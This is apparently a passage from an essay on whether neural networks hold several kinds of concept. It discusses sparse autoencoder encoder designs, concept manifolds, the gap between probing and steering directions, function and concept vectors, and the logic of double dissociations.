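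The list of features also includes fewer kinds of vehicle than it seems to. A neuron is a direction along one axis of activation space, and an SAE element is a direction learned without labels. A circuit component is anything that contributes to a particular behavior, so it could also be a neuron or a direction.

The differences therefore fall into three groups:

| What differs | Examples |
|---|---|
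| What is represented (content) | An attribute that people have a word for, or a pattern that they don't; an object, a property or a whole fact |
| What does the representing (vehicle) | A neuron, a direction, a region or a curved surface in activation space; a stored image patch; an encoded phrase |
| How researchers found it (method) | Labeled examples, clustering, SAE training, phrases from a language model |

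Differences in content give a reason to define "concept" in several ways, but differences in method alone do not. Williams and colleagues cite the philosopher David Chalmers, who notes that a network could represent entire facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France, as well as objects and properties. To learn whether a model believes a claim, a researcher needs to find something different from what would show that the model recognizes Paris.

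Williams and colleagues also question whether a network has one correct set of parts. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, cells and molecules, and none of these levels is the only real one. In SAEs, a larger dictionary often replaces one element with several narrower ones, an effect called feature splitting. Researchers tend to regard this as a problem, but Williams and colleagues think that may be only because researchers expect a single right answer. They recommend judging a set of parts by how well it helps people understand, predict and change the network.

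Joshi and colleagues likewise suggest that different tasks require different levels of detail. Classifying inputs requires only enough knowledge of the representation to draw a flat boundary in it. Steering may require finding the group of dimensions that a concept occupies, and editing a piece of knowledge requires finding the individual elements. This is a good argument for several descriptions of a network but a weaker one for several kinds of concept, because different descriptions can apply to the same thing, as a street map and a subway map can to the same city.

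### Encoders and the shapes of concepts

The choice of definition matters more if it affects which concepts a researcher can find. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, argue that this happens with SAEs. The encoder of an ordinary SAE works in two steps. It first gives each dictionary element a score, by weighting the numbers in the activation and adding a constant, much as a linear probe does. It then adjusts the scores according to a rule that differs between designs:

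- A **ReLU** encoder turns negative scores into zeros.
- A **JumpReLU** encoder turns a score into zero unless it exceeds a threshold learned in training.
- A **TopK** encoder keeps the k highest scores, if they are positive, and turns the rest into zeros.

For ReLU and TopK, this means replacing the list of scores with the nearest list the rule allows, an operation mathematicians call a projection. JumpReLU combines two projections.

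The rule determines which activations can make an element active. Hindupur and colleagues call this set the element's receptive field, a term from neuroscience. An element can stand for exactly one concept only if its receptive field covers that concept's examples and no others. Hindupur and colleagues describe this relationship as a duality, because researchers can work out what shape of concept an encoder suits, or start with the shape and design an encoder for it.

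A hypothetical example in two dimensions shows how the designs differ. Suppose that each restaurant review produces an activation with two numbers, one for how much it praises the food and one for how much it praises the service. There are five reviews:

```
service
 5 |  D           C
 4 |
 3 |        B
 2 |
 1 |  A           E
 0 +------------------
   0  1  2  3  4  5   food
```

Of five restaurant reviews, A is lukewarm, B is fairly good, C is a rave, D mainly praises the service and E mainly praises the food. A researcher wants an element that is active on fairly good reviews like B, but not on lukewarm ones like A or raves like C.

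No ReLU element can do this. It is active wherever a weighted sum exceeds some cutoff, so its receptive field is everything on one side of a straight line (or, in higher dimensions, a hyperplane). B is halfway between A and C, so its weighted sum is the average of theirs. If B's sum exceeds the cutoff, A's or C's must too. JumpReLU has the same limitation.

A TopK encoder compares the elements with one another. Suppose k is 1 and three elements have the weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.7, 0.7). The scores for B are 3, 3 and 4.2, so the encoder selects the third element. It also selects the third element for A and C, because all three reviews lie in the same direction from the origin. If we ignore the constants, tripling an activation triples every score and leaves the ranking unchanged. The encoder selects the second element for D and the first for E. A TopK encoder can therefore separate concepts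 that differ in angle, but not ones that differ only in distance from the origin.

TopK also allows the same number of active elements for every input. With k = 1, the third element can reconstruct A, B and C almost perfectly, because they lie on a line. But the second element can only reconstruct D as (0, 5), which loses the information about the food. Concepts that spread over more dimensions need a larger k, so the design works best if all concepts have the same number of dimensions.

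Hindupur and colleagues designed an encoder called SpaDE to avoid both problems. It measures the squared distance from the activation to each of a set of landmarks, instead of computing weighted sums. It assigns the landmarks weights that add up to 1, with larger weights for nearer landmarks and zero for distant ones. If there is a landmark at each of the five reviews, SpaDE can give all the weight to B's landmark when the activation is at B, and it gives half each to A's and B's when the activation is halfway between them. However, SpaDE requires distance to separate the concepts.

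### What the SAEs missed

To test these predictions, Hindupur and colleagues trained all four kinds of SAE on artificial data in which each concept was a cluster of points. They scored each element by F1, which is 1 if the element is active on every example of a concept and on nothing else.

One experiment used two-dimensional clusters. The best ReLU and JumpReLU elements scored 1 on a cluster that a straight line could separate from the rest, but never above 0.5 on one that no straight line could separate. TopK did fairly poorly on both clusters, although its best element captured the first quite well. SpaDE scored 1 on both.

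The other experiment used a 128-dimensional space with five clusters that varied along 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80 percent of the variation in a cluster only when k exceeded the cluster's number of dimensions, and even the smallest cluster required a k of about 8. The other three designs used more elements for the larger clusters and reached 80 percent on nearly all of them across the settings tested.

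These results show that the limits are real, but on data built to expose them. Activations from trained networks are better evidence that the limits matter in practice. Hindupur and colleagues trained small language models on sentences from an artificial grammar and treated the parts of speech as concepts. SpaDE's best elements scored 1. ReLU and JumpReLU scored lower and peaked at different settings for different parts of speech, and TopK needed a different k for each part of speech. The researchers also looked for elements that matched ten kinds of object in the activations of DINOv2, an image model. SpaDE's elements were the most selective for all ten and perfectly selective for four, including the French horn.

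This doesn't make SpaDE the right definition of a concept. Each example in these tests belonged to only one category, which suits an encoder that divides a fixed total weight among its landmarks. SpaDE also split one of the artificial clusters in two. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B, and SpaDE explained only about 62 percent of the variation in the model's activations. They required more than 85 percent for their main experiments.

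Another question is whether a concept needs an element of its own. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) define a concept as a set of examples, the all-or-nothing version of Kůr and colleagues' function from inputs to numbers. They prove that a group of ReLU elements can isolate a concept as long as no other examples lie inside the smallest convex region around it, which in two dimensions is the shape of a rubber band stretched around the concept's examples. In the restaurant example, one element could be active when the two numbers add up to more than 4, and another when they add up to less than 8. Of A, B and C, only B would activate both.

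So a concept that no single ReLU element can represent is not necessarily missing. But the theorem establishes only that suitable elements could exist, and training may not find them. Hindupur and colleagues compared the complete lists of element activities for different examples. With both ReLU and JumpReLU, the lists for three of the clusters were so similar that a clustering algorithm merged those clusters.

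Zhang and colleagues also distinguish three standards for saying that an SAE has learned a concept:

- **Detection** requires a group of elements to be active together on all the concept's examples, but they may be active on other examples too. The element with the cutoff at 4 detects B, though it is also active on C.
- **Separation** requires them to be active together on those examples and no others in the data. If the data contain only A, B and C, the pair of elements separates B.
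- **Approximation** also counts mistakes in parts of activation space where there are no data. The pair does badly by this standard, because both elements are active throughout a long diagonal strip, which includes the positions of D and E.

Finding elements for a given concept is also a different task from finding a concept for a given element. In Zhang and colleagues' illustration, three elements cover all the tigers, but one of them also covers cars. Someone who starts with the human concept of a tiger will find all three elements, while someone who starts with that one element will find tigers and cars together. That element responds to two concepts if only human categories count as concepts, but to one if any set of examples that activates an element is a concept.

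### Concepts as directions and concepts as points

SpaDE differs from the other designs in both what its dictionary elements are and how it selects them. Bhalla and colleagues describe this as a contrast between concepts as directions and concepts as points. Both kinds of SAE reconstruct an activation as a weighted sum of dictionary vectors.

If concepts are directions, each vector has length 1 and each weight can be zero or any positive number. The possible reconstructions form a cone that extends from the origin without limit. If concepts are points, the vectors can have any length, but the weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. The possible reconstructions then form the convex hull of the points, which is the region a rubber band would enclose if stretched around them.

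In the restaurant example, the cone formed by the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) includes everything above and to the right of the origin. The convex hull of the points A, C, D and E is the square with those corners. An even more enthusiastic review at (10, 10) is inside the cone but outside the square, and the closest point to it in the square is C.

The choice also changes how many concepts there are. A single diagonal direction can reconstruct A, B and C at strengths of about 1.4, 4.2 and 7.1, which makes them three amounts of one concept, favorability. Landmarks at A, B and C also reconstruct them, but as three concepts: lukewarm, fairly good and rave. Reconstruction error is zero in both cases, so we can't use it to decide which count is right.

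Points work less well for concepts that vary independently. The four corner reviews combine high or low praise for food with high or low praise for service. Two directions can describe all four reviews, and the strength of one gives the praise for food regardless of the service. If the corners are landmarks, each stands for a combination, and none stands for praise for food alone. High praise for food by itself would be at (5, 0), which is 1 unit from the nearest corner. Bhalla and colleagues prove more generally that if two concepts occupy perpendicular subspaces and activations add them together, landmarks that closely follow the data must stay some distance from either concept on its own. They therefore use directions in the rest of their analysis, although they suggest that separate groups of landmarks for different concepts might avoid the problem.

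Some concepts don't correspond neatly to one direction or one point. Bhalla and colleagues recorded Llama's activations for nine concepts that take a range of values. The activations for temperatures formed a line, days of the week a circle, years a coil, and colors a bowl-like surface. The researchers call these shapes manifolds. When they moved an activation from one value toward the next, the model's predictions shifted smoothly, so the shapes affect the model's behavior.

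They then trained five designs of direction-based SAE on the same model. The SAEs represented each shape with many partly redundant elements, each active on part of it, even though a few elements whose directions span a circle's plane could in principle represent the circle. In the case of calendar years, some elements were active on years with the same last digit, while others carried information about the decade. A researcher would have to look at the whole group to understand how the model represents years.

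A pluralist can conclude that a single direction is too narrow a definition of a concept's vehicle, but a unifier could broaden the definition instead of adding others. Bhalla and colleagues propose a model in which each activation is a sum of points on a few manifolds. In this model, a direction is the simplest manifold, a straight ray. So researchers don't have to adopt several definitions just because concepts vary in shape.

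### From theories of concepts to machine learning

None of these definitions comes from the psychological debate. Otsuka (2024), in *What Machine Learning Tells Us About the Mathematical Structure of Concepts*, connects the two by sorting theories of concepts according to their mathematics:

| Approach | Related view of human concepts | Example in machine learning | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
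| Abstraction | Concepts are definitions | Hierarchies of terms in early expert systems | Lattices (structures that order concepts by generality) |
| Similarity | Prototypes and exemplars | Word vectors that are close when meanings are similar | Spaces with distances |
| Function | Theories | Networks that learn a smooth surface of possible faces | Manifolds |
| Invariance | Concepts let people simulate how things change | Networks that recognize a face wherever it is in an image | Groups of transformations |

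The functional approach is the least obvious. Otsuka's example is healthy food. People have some idea of how foods relate to nutrients, and they define healthy foods as those low in calories and high in fiber and protein, rather than by listing kale, lentils and whole grains. Similarly, relationships between the parts of a face limit which combinations are possible, so the possible faces occupy only a small, curved part of the space of all images.

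Otsuka's comparison is a useful guide to the mathematics, but it doesn't carry Machery's distinctions over to networks. Otsuka puts prototypes and exemplars in the same category because both involve distances, while Machery treats them as different kinds of concept. The comparison is also only between models, and Otsuka takes no position on whether brains work like neural networks.

Otsuka cites Machery's argument that concepts are disunified, but emphasizes links between the approaches rather than inferring that machine learning needs several definitions. For example, researchers have combined similarity with abstraction by placing word vectors in a curved space that can also represent a hierarchy. Machery would probably reply, as he did to Danks, that shared mathematics doesn't imply a shared process. Williams and colleagues do defend a kind of pluralism, but they base it on how scientists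 explain mechanisms, not on Machery or Weiskopf.

Weiskopf argues that there are several kinds of concept because several kinds of structure fill the same role. Someone could still adapt this argument to networks, where the role might be to carry information about something and let the network use that information to produce suitable behavior. Directions, curved surfaces and groups of elements all seem able to fill that role.

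This would support only half of Weiskopf's pluralism. If a network represents days with a circle and praise with a direction, it has more than one kind of concept, but it may still have only one concept of Monday. To find the equivalent of Amira's several cat concepts, researchers would need to find two vehicles for Monday that contain different information or have different functions.

### Several things or one thing measured badly

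A unifier can reply that the methods are imperfect measurements of a single thing. Some of the disagreement between them does seem to be measurement error. Poeta and colleagues describe a study that applied TCAV to the same model with two sets of example images, then compared the resulting vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity was 0.27 for "ceiling", 0.01 for "bag" and −0.02 for "rock", and below 0.1 on average. Few people would conclude from these results that the model has two kinds of concept of a bag.

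Joshi and colleagues explain results like this by suggesting that a concept may occupy a subspace with several dimensions, and that each dataset may reveal only one direction in it. If favorability occupies the whole plane in the restaurant example, a researcher whose examples differ mostly in praise for food will find a direction close to (1, 0), and one whose examples differ mostly in praise for service will find one close to (0, 1). These directions are almost perpendicular, but each captures part of the same concept.

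Bhalla and colleagues found a similar pattern across SAEs. The dictionary vectors of different SAEs matched poorly, especially when one of them was SpaDE. But the SAEs agreed closely when the researchers compared how active the elements were on inputs from a single manifold, such as days of the week. They conclude that the SAEs preserve the manifold's shape, even though the individual elements differ.

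The agreement among SAEs is weaker evidence for unity than it appears. Bhalla and colleagues point out that an SAE that reconstructs activations well has to preserve their geometry. Accurate SAEs would therefore tend to agree about the circle of days whether or not the network treats it as a unit. The smooth changes in the model's predictions are better evidence because they don't depend on any SAE.

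Researchers also need a rule for grouping elements before they can say that several elements belong to one concept. Bhalla and colleagues found that elements for the same manifold often don't point in similar directions, and that grouping them by how their activities depend on one another worked better than grouping them by direction. Their method can group elements that are rarely active together. For example, an element for Monday may be inactive whenever one for Friday is active. Psychological hybridists hold that the parts of a concept become active together, so their rule would put these two elements in different concepts.

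Researchers should check that two methods are meant to measure the same thing before testing whether they do. Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to state their estimand, the exact quantity that a method is meant to estimate. Probing and steering have different estimands, so their results can disagree without either being wrong, just as height and weight can rank people differently even when both are measured correctly.

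When the methods are meant to estimate the same quantity, the two views make different predictions. If the methods are imperfect measurements of one thing, their results should get closer as researchers use larger and better-matched sets of examples. Researchers should also be able to predict the differences that remain. For example, they should be able to predict from the circle of days and an encoder's design which parts of the circle its elements will cover. Hindupur and colleagues' successful predictions about ReLU and TopK SAEs are a start, because they explain the SAEs' different failures by their encoders. Pluralism becomes more plausible if large differences remain that researchers can't predict from any common structure.

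The most direct test is to change one candidate vehicle while leaving the other alone. Joshi and colleagues compare this to using a magnet to tell apart two iron filings that look and weigh the same, only one of which is magnetized. Suppose a network has two candidate vehicles for praise. If removing one damages the network's ability to recognize praise but not to write it, and removing the other does the reverse, there is a good case for two vehicles with different functions. If changing either one always has the same effects, there is little reason to count two.

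Such a test can't separate two vehicles that always vary together in the data, because they would look like one. Likewise, in Joshi and colleagues' example, a method can't recover sentiment and topic separately if they always change together. The psychologists' warning that a single system can sometimes produce a double dissociation also applies. Interpretability researchers can check for this more easily than psychologists can, because they can repeat the intervention at many strengths and in many places on the same network.

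The measurement reply is weaker when the representations differ in content. Better data might show that two directions for "bag" belong to one subspace, but they wouldn't make a representation of Paris the same as a representation of the fact that Paris is the capital of France. Someone who wants a single definition could call both of them concepts, or reserve the word for the first and call the second a belief or a proposition.

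## Whether detecting a concept and steering by it use the same representation

Three studies from 2026 compared detecting a concept in a language model with steering by it, and all of them found cases where the best direction for detection was not the best for steering. For example, the direction that best identifies favorable reviews may not be the best one to add when the model should write something favorable. A pluralist could infer that "concept" refers to at least two things inside one model. Whether this follows depends on why the best directions differ, and the studies suggest different reasons.

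### Why the best detector can be a poor push

Even a model with one simple representation of praise could show a gap between detecting praise and steering by it, because a measurement can use quantities that have no effect on the thing being measured. For example, someone can weigh a cat by stepping on a scale with it and subtracting their own weight, but losing weight won't make the cat heavier.

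The same can happen in a hypothetical model whose activations contain two numbers. The first rises with praise and with the writer's emotion, and the second rises only with emotion. Negative reviews average (0, 0) and positive ones (1, 0), so the mean difference is (1, 0). Within each group, each number has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.8 because emotional writers tend to score high on both.

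An angry complaint might have the activation (1.2, 1.5). A probe that uses the mean difference as its weights gives it a score of 1.2. This is above 0.5, the halfway point between the two averages, so the probe mistakes the complaint for a favorable review. A better probe subtracts part of the second number to cancel out the emotion. The best weights come from a standard formula, the Fisher discriminant:

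best probe = (within-class covariance)⁻¹ × mean difference

With these numbers, the result points along (1, −0.8). The complaint now scores 1.2 − 0.8 × 1.5 = 0, and the probe classifies it correctly.

Researchers compare the two probes over many reviews using AUROC, the probability that a random positive review scores higher than a random negative one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve, AUROC depends only on the gap between the two average scores divided by the standard deviation within each group. The gap is 1 for both probes. The standard deviation is 1 for the mean difference and 0.6 for the better probe (the square root of 1 + 0.64 − 1.28). AUROC is therefore about 0.76 for the mean difference and about 0.88 for the better probe.

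The better probe points about 39 degrees away from the mean difference. Used as a steering vector, it would raise the first number and lower the second, making the text more favorable but also less emotional. A push of length 1 along the probe moves the activation only 0.78 in the direction that separates positive from negative reviews.

But the two directions are closely related. Multiplying the probe (1, −0.8) by the covariance gives (1 − 0.64, 0.8 − 0.8), or (0.36, 0), which points along the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker derive the general version, drawing on a 2014 paper by Haufe and colleagues about interpreting the weights of similar models in brain imaging.

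### Between the probe and the mean difference

Sadeghi and Becker tested whether real models show such a gap. Earlier studies had mostly compared one trained probe with the mean difference, but they built a continuous family of directions between the two:

direction = (within-class covariance + λ × identity matrix)⁻¹ × mean difference

In the two-number example, this gives (1, −0.8 / (1 + λ)). The angle to the mean difference is 39 degrees when λ is 0, 22 degrees when it is 1, and 4 degrees when it is 10. Activation scale varies greatly between models, so Sadeghi and Becker express λ as a multiple of τ, the average variance per dimension.

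The experiments used three models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, and two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment. For truthfulness, they measured how much steering raised the likelihood of the true answer to a question relative to the most likely false one. For sentiment, they measured the odds that the model would continue a review with a positive word instead of a negative one. They compared all directions at steering strengths that had the same side effect on unrelated text.

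In all six combinations of model and concept, probing worked best near λ = τ, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 at the mean difference. Steering worked best much closer to the mean difference, with λ between 10 and 316 times τ. For truthfulness, the direction at λ = τ had only 21 to 64 percent of the mean difference's steering effect. Gemma was the most extreme case. Its mean difference for truthfulness steered the model but was barely better than guessing as a probe.

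When Sadeghi and Becker repeated the test at ten depths in each model, the best steering directions were closer to the mean difference than the best probes were in 59 of 60 cases, though the ranges of best directions overlapped in four of those 59. The one exception was an early layer of Llama, where the mean difference didn't steer truthfulness.

The results for sentiment were less stable. At first the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, and an intermediate direction did 27 to 56 percent better. But the probe had used up to 120 words of each review, while the steering prompts used only the first 24. When both used the same texts, the direction at λ = τ had only 22 to 54 percent of the mean difference's effect, and the intermediate direction kept a clear advantage only in Qwen. So although the exact position of the best steering direction isn't robust, the gap between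 probing and steering is.

Sadeghi and Becker also checked whether simple geometry could explain the gap. They assumed that a push affects the model's behavior only through its component along the mean difference. They then predicted the steering effect of every direction from its angle to the mean difference and how hard they could push before reaching the limit on side effects. The predictions correctly located the best steering directions in all six cases and correlated with the measured effects at 0.91 to 1.00. The predicted effects were too low in some cases, including sentiment in Llama and Qwen, so other components of the push must sometimes matter.

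The best probe and the mean difference look like two uses of one set of statistics. Both come from the same averages and covariance, and the mean difference can be calculated from the probe. A hybridist could call them two aspects of one concept. Someone who wants a single definition could say that the probe is a measuring instrument, like the subtraction in the case of the cat, and not part of the model's representation. Neither would have to accept that the model has two concepts of truth.

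The geometry also doesn't show that the model has only one representation of truth. If the model had separate mechanisms for recognizing and producing true statements, and both were active while it read the examples, both would contribute to the mean difference.

The mean difference isn't always the better steering direction, either. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) examines which instruction a model follows when two conflict, such as one asking for plain text and one for JSON. In Llama 3.1 8B, the mean difference separated the cases best, but steering with it scored only 0.156 and made the model refuse and repeat itself. An average of four probes, each trained on a different conflict, scored up to 0.53. Perhaps averaging removed what was specific to each conflict. Sadeghi and Becker's third concept, "unknown" (whether the model can reach a correct answer), also fits their pattern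 less well. In Qwen and Gemma, the probe made the model say "I don't know" about as often as the mean difference did.

### Carrying directions from one model to another

Sadeghi and Becker also asked whether models agree more about how to detect a concept than about how to steer by it. They used neutral text to fit linear maps between the activations of each pair of models, then used these maps to transfer probes and mean differences between the models.

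Probes and steering vectors have to be converted differently when moved from one model to another. Suppose model B represents everything as model A does, except that its first number is ten times as large. A steering vector of (1, 1) in A becomes (10, 1) in B. But a probe with weights (1, 1) becomes (0.1, 1), because otherwise it would give the first number ten times too much weight. The two vectors are identical in A but point in very different directions in B, even though the models represent the same information.

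Three models and two concepts gave twelve comparisons. The carried probes kept 81 to 91 percent of the above-chance AUROC of the receiving model's own probe. The carried mean differences kept 44 to 93 percent of the effect of the receiving model's own, a smaller share than the probes kept in 11 of the 12 comparisons. But nine of the twelve were inconclusive by the thresholds Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance.

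Part of the difference comes from using AUROC, which hardly falls for a nearly perfect probe even if the gap between the groups shrinks considerably relative to the spread. Measured by that gap, the probes kept only 65 to 79 percent of their performance, and they beat steering in 9 of the 12 comparisons. The maps also fitted the texts about truth and sentiment less well than neutral text, which could explain some of the lost steering effect. These results are weak evidence that models share detection more than control, and weaker evidence that any one model has separate representations for detection and control.

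### Function vectors and concept vectors

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, found a gap that is harder to explain as two uses of the same statistics, because it involves different parts of the model. They studied how models learn a relation between words from examples in the prompt, such as completing "hot → cold, big → small, clean →" with "dirty".

The prompts covered seven relations: opposites, synonyms, categories, causes and effects, translations, past tenses and plurals. Each relation appeared in three formats, which were open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions involving French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions in English. Each relation had 50 prompts per format, for a total of 1,050. The study used two Llama and two Qwen models.

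Opiełka and colleagues looked for the relations in attention heads, components that bring information from earlier words to the current one. Every layer has dozens of heads, and each head produces a vector that the model adds to the activation. They ranked the heads in two ways.

The first ranking used activation patching, which tests for a causal effect. The researchers replaced words in a prompt so that its examples no longer showed a relation, as in "house → cold, eagle → small, clean →". They then replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts and recorded how much more likely the right answer ("dirty") became. The sum of the outputs of the highest-ranked heads is a function vector.

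The second ranking tested whether a head represents a relation in the same way in every format. The researchers compared each head's outputs on every pair of prompts. A head ranked high if its outputs were similar for prompts with the same relation, whatever the format, and different for prompts with different relations. A concept vector is the sum of the high-ranking heads' outputs.

The top of the two rankings had almost nothing in common:

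| Heads taken from each ranking | Shared in Llama 8B | Shared in Llama 70B | Shared in Qwen 7B | Shared in Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Top 20 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Top 100 | 28 | 6 | 39 | 13 |

The separation is less complete further down the ranking. The two sets of 100 heads share 28, whereas two random sets of that size would share about ten, since Llama 8B has 1,024 heads. Apparently different heads matter most for each purpose, but many contribute a little to both. The top of the ranking matters more, since only a few heads had a measurable causal effect.

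The two kinds of vector also contain different information. The function vector for opposites in an open-ended prompt was nearly perpendicular to the one in a multiple-choice prompt. Concept vectors grouped mainly by relation, though they retained some information about format. This grouping is partly due to the method, since the researchers chose the heads used for concept vectors for being similar across formats.

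Opiełka and colleagues gave the models prompts that mixed examples of one relation with examples of English-to-French translation, and tried to steer them toward the first relation. In one case, Llama 70B was given "salty →" to complete, and the probability of its opposite, "sweet", was only 2 percent. The function vector from English open-ended prompts raised this by 56 percentage points. But the one from French prompts mostly raised the probability of French words, and the one from multiple-choice prompts raised that of an opening bracket, as if the model were about to choose option (a). The concept vectors from the three formats all raised the probability of "sweet", by 49, 54 and 35 points.

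Function vectors generally had larger effects when the formats matched, while concept vectors had smaller but more consistent effects. When the mixed prompts were in Spanish, concept vectors from English prompts made the models more likely to give the Spanish opposite. Concept vectors therefore seem to represent oppositeness, while the prompt determines the language. But they did very little when the prompt contained no examples, so they may only strengthen a relation that the model has already detected.

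*Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2025), an earlier study of two Llama models, found that a model can also have the right concept vector and still answer incorrectly. It found no equivalent vector for "previous" and "next", which the models represented differently depending on whether the task involved familiar lists, such as days of the week, or arbitrary strings of letters or words. A probe trained on one of these tasks might seem to have found the concept of "next" when the model has no general representation of it.

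This is the closest case so far to Amira's several concepts of a cat. One model has two vehicles for the relation between opposites. They are in mostly different components, carry different information, and affect the model's answers differently. A pluralist can reasonably count two concepts. Someone who prefers to count one concept of opposites could reply that the vehicles have different contents, because one represents opposites and the other represents something like opposites in a multiple-choice question. The vehicles would then represent two different things, as the concepts of a dog and of a barking dog do.

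### Angles between directions

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, tried to measure the gap between detecting a behavior and controlling it as the angle between the directions used for each. The angle should be near 0 degrees if the same direction does both, and near 90 if the two directions are unrelated. In Gemma 2 2B, a small model with 2,304-dimensional activations, they reported angles of roughly 0 degrees for output format and 83 degrees for hallucination.

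To test format, Galeone and colleagues asked the model to answer sums in JSON. It always wrapped the answer in code-block markers unless the prompt told it not to. A language model chooses each word or symbol by comparing its activation with a stored vector for every item in its vocabulary. Galeone and colleagues subtracted the vector for the code-block marker from the vector for an opening brace, which begins a plain JSON answer. The resulting direction distinguished the two formats, and adding it removed the markers every time. None of 100 random directions did so.

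They used the same vector for detecting and steering, though, so the angle between the two had to be 0 degrees. When they built a second detector for format from the model's activations, it was nearly perpendicular to the first.

To study hallucination, Galeone and colleagues asked the model about 50 invented things, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 real ones. A linear probe separated the two groups perfectly from the fifth layer onward, but the model still made up answers to about 70 percent of the questions about invented things. They built a detection direction from the vectors of words that begin cautious answers, such as "Unfortunately", minus those of words that begin confident ones, such as "Paris". They built a refusal direction in the same way, from words such as "cannot" minus words such as "Yes". The cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.12, an angle of 83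 degrees. In three other models, it was between 0.13 and 0.20.

This number depends heavily on which words are chosen. Both directions add the vector for "I" and subtract the vector for "The", while one adds the vector for "It" and the other subtracts it. If the vectors for different words were perpendicular and equally long, these shared words alone would produce a cosine of about 0.11. Galeone and colleagues used the same word lists for every model, so the lists may explain much of the agreement between models.

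There is a bigger problem with treating the angle as evidence of two representations. Galeone and colleagues built another detector from the difference between the average activations for invented and real things. It also separated them almost perfectly, but it was about 83 degrees from the first. If an angle of 83 degrees showed that detection and refusal use different representations, it would also show that the model uses two representations to detect the same thing. In a space with thousands of dimensions, many nearly perpendicular directions can separate the same two groups. Galeone and colleagues accept this and conclude that the angle doesn't predict whether a behavior can be steered.

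Their behavioral results are more informative, but more mixed than the title suggests. The detector they built from activations made the model refuse less often, but adding the detection direction they built from words reduced made-up answers from about 70 to about 40 percent. In a small test with 20 invented things, adding the word-based direction raised refusals from 60 to 85 percent, while the part of the refusal direction perpendicular to it raised them to 80 percent.

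A direction rotated 15 degrees from detection toward refusal worked better. On harder questions about invented dates and events, it raised refusals from 13 to 60 percent, and it caused only one false refusal in 55 questions about real things. But the only baseline for these questions was no steering, so the result doesn't show that the rotation caused the improvement.

The refusal direction separated invented from real things only moderately well, with an AUROC of about 0.7, whereas the format direction worked almost perfectly for both detection and steering. Galeone and colleagues consider this the real difference between the two behaviors. It is stronger evidence than the angles that the model's representation of Norlandia as unfamiliar is partly separate from what makes it refuse.

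### What a dissociation can establish

Galeone and colleagues describe their findings as a double dissociation and conclude that detecting and acting are separate computations. Gemma detects invented things but usually makes up an answer. Llama refuses to answer, even though its detection direction, like Gemma's, is nearly perpendicular to its refusal direction.

This isn't a double dissociation in the usual sense. Davies writes in *Double Dissociation* that Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced the term in 1955 for two patients with opposite impairments and injuries in different parts of the brain. The second patient is important because a single patient might only show that one task is easier to disrupt. Llama isn't equivalent to the second patient, because it answers questions about real things and refuses those about invented ones, so it must be able to tell them apart. Galeone and colleagues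 acknowledge that this information must reach its refusals by some route that their directions don't capture.

Opiełka and colleagues showed half of the pattern. Patching the heads behind function vectors restores the right answers, while patching those behind concept vectors doesn't. This held when they patched a head's output from one prompt format into another, although the effects on multiple-choice prompts were tiny. Showing the other half would require disabling the concept-vector heads and finding that the model still completes each prompt but no longer represents what the formats have in common.

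Even a complete double dissociation wouldn't prove that there are two systems. Davies argues that psychologists infer separate systems as the best explanation of the evidence, and other explanations can turn out to be better. Chater points out in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* that two tasks can dissociate even if they share almost all their mechanisms. For example, someone who has lost their voice can write the answer to a sum but not say it, and someone with a broken hand can say it but not write it. This doesn't show that people have separate systems of arithmetic for speaking and writing. Detecting praise and writing it could likewise share nearly everything except the last few steps.

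*Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* tests the inference on a simple electrical system whose structure is known. It finds that damaging the parts one by one produces double dissociations that needn't match the system's modules, and typically won't.

In a network, researchers also have to compare the effects of damage on two abilities. Suppose disabling an attention head lowers a comprehension score by 2 points and a writing score by 4. The head is more important for writing only if a point means the same on both scales. In *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), researchers disabled one component of a language model at a time. They withdrew their index of selective damage because its scale wasn't well defined.

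One proposed remedy, which *State-trace analysis* examines in an artificial network, is to plot one score against the other under many conditions. If all the points lie on a single curve, one process could explain both scores; otherwise there is probably more than one. The two scores don't need to have the same units.

Finding two mechanisms still wouldn't settle whether there are two kinds of concept. In *Dissociable Realization and Kind Splitting*, Craver (2004) notes that each kidney can fail without the other, but nobody thinks there are two kinds of blood filtering. He argues that scientists should split a kind only if the mechanisms also differ in what triggers them, what they contribute to or how they arose. Memory for facts and memory for skills differ in all these ways, so there is a good case for treating them as two kinds.

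Sadeghi and Becker haven't shown that the best probe corresponds to a separate mechanism in the model, so their directions don't meet this standard. Function vectors and concept vectors are better candidates because they come from mostly different heads, one depends much more on the prompt's format, and only function vectors can readily start a task that the prompt doesn't already suggest.

But Opiełka and colleagues offer two explanations of how the two kinds of heads are related. Concept-vector heads might detect the relation and pass it on to function-vector heads, which apply it. The two would then be cooperating parts of one system, much as hybridists describe the parts of a concept. Alternatively, the concept-vector heads might be a backup that works independently. That would fit pluralism better, though a backup that did exactly the same job would be more a duplicate than a distinct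 kind of representation. Researchers could test this by disabling the concept-vector heads and checking whether the outputs of the function-vector heads change.

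## Whether one network contains prototypes, exemplars and theories

The attention heads behind function vectors and concept vectors carry different information, but neither set stores a prototype, an exemplar or a theory in Machery's sense. Both sets represent relations such as oppositeness, rather than the typical features of dogs or the particular dogs the model has processed. A network can therefore have several kinds of representation without having the three that Machery describes.

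To look for prototypes, exemplars and theories in a network, researchers can build inputs on which a summary, a stored case and a rule lead to different answers. They can then see which answer the network gives and which of its parts produce it. The moth in the first section was such an input, because the three approaches assigned it to three different species.

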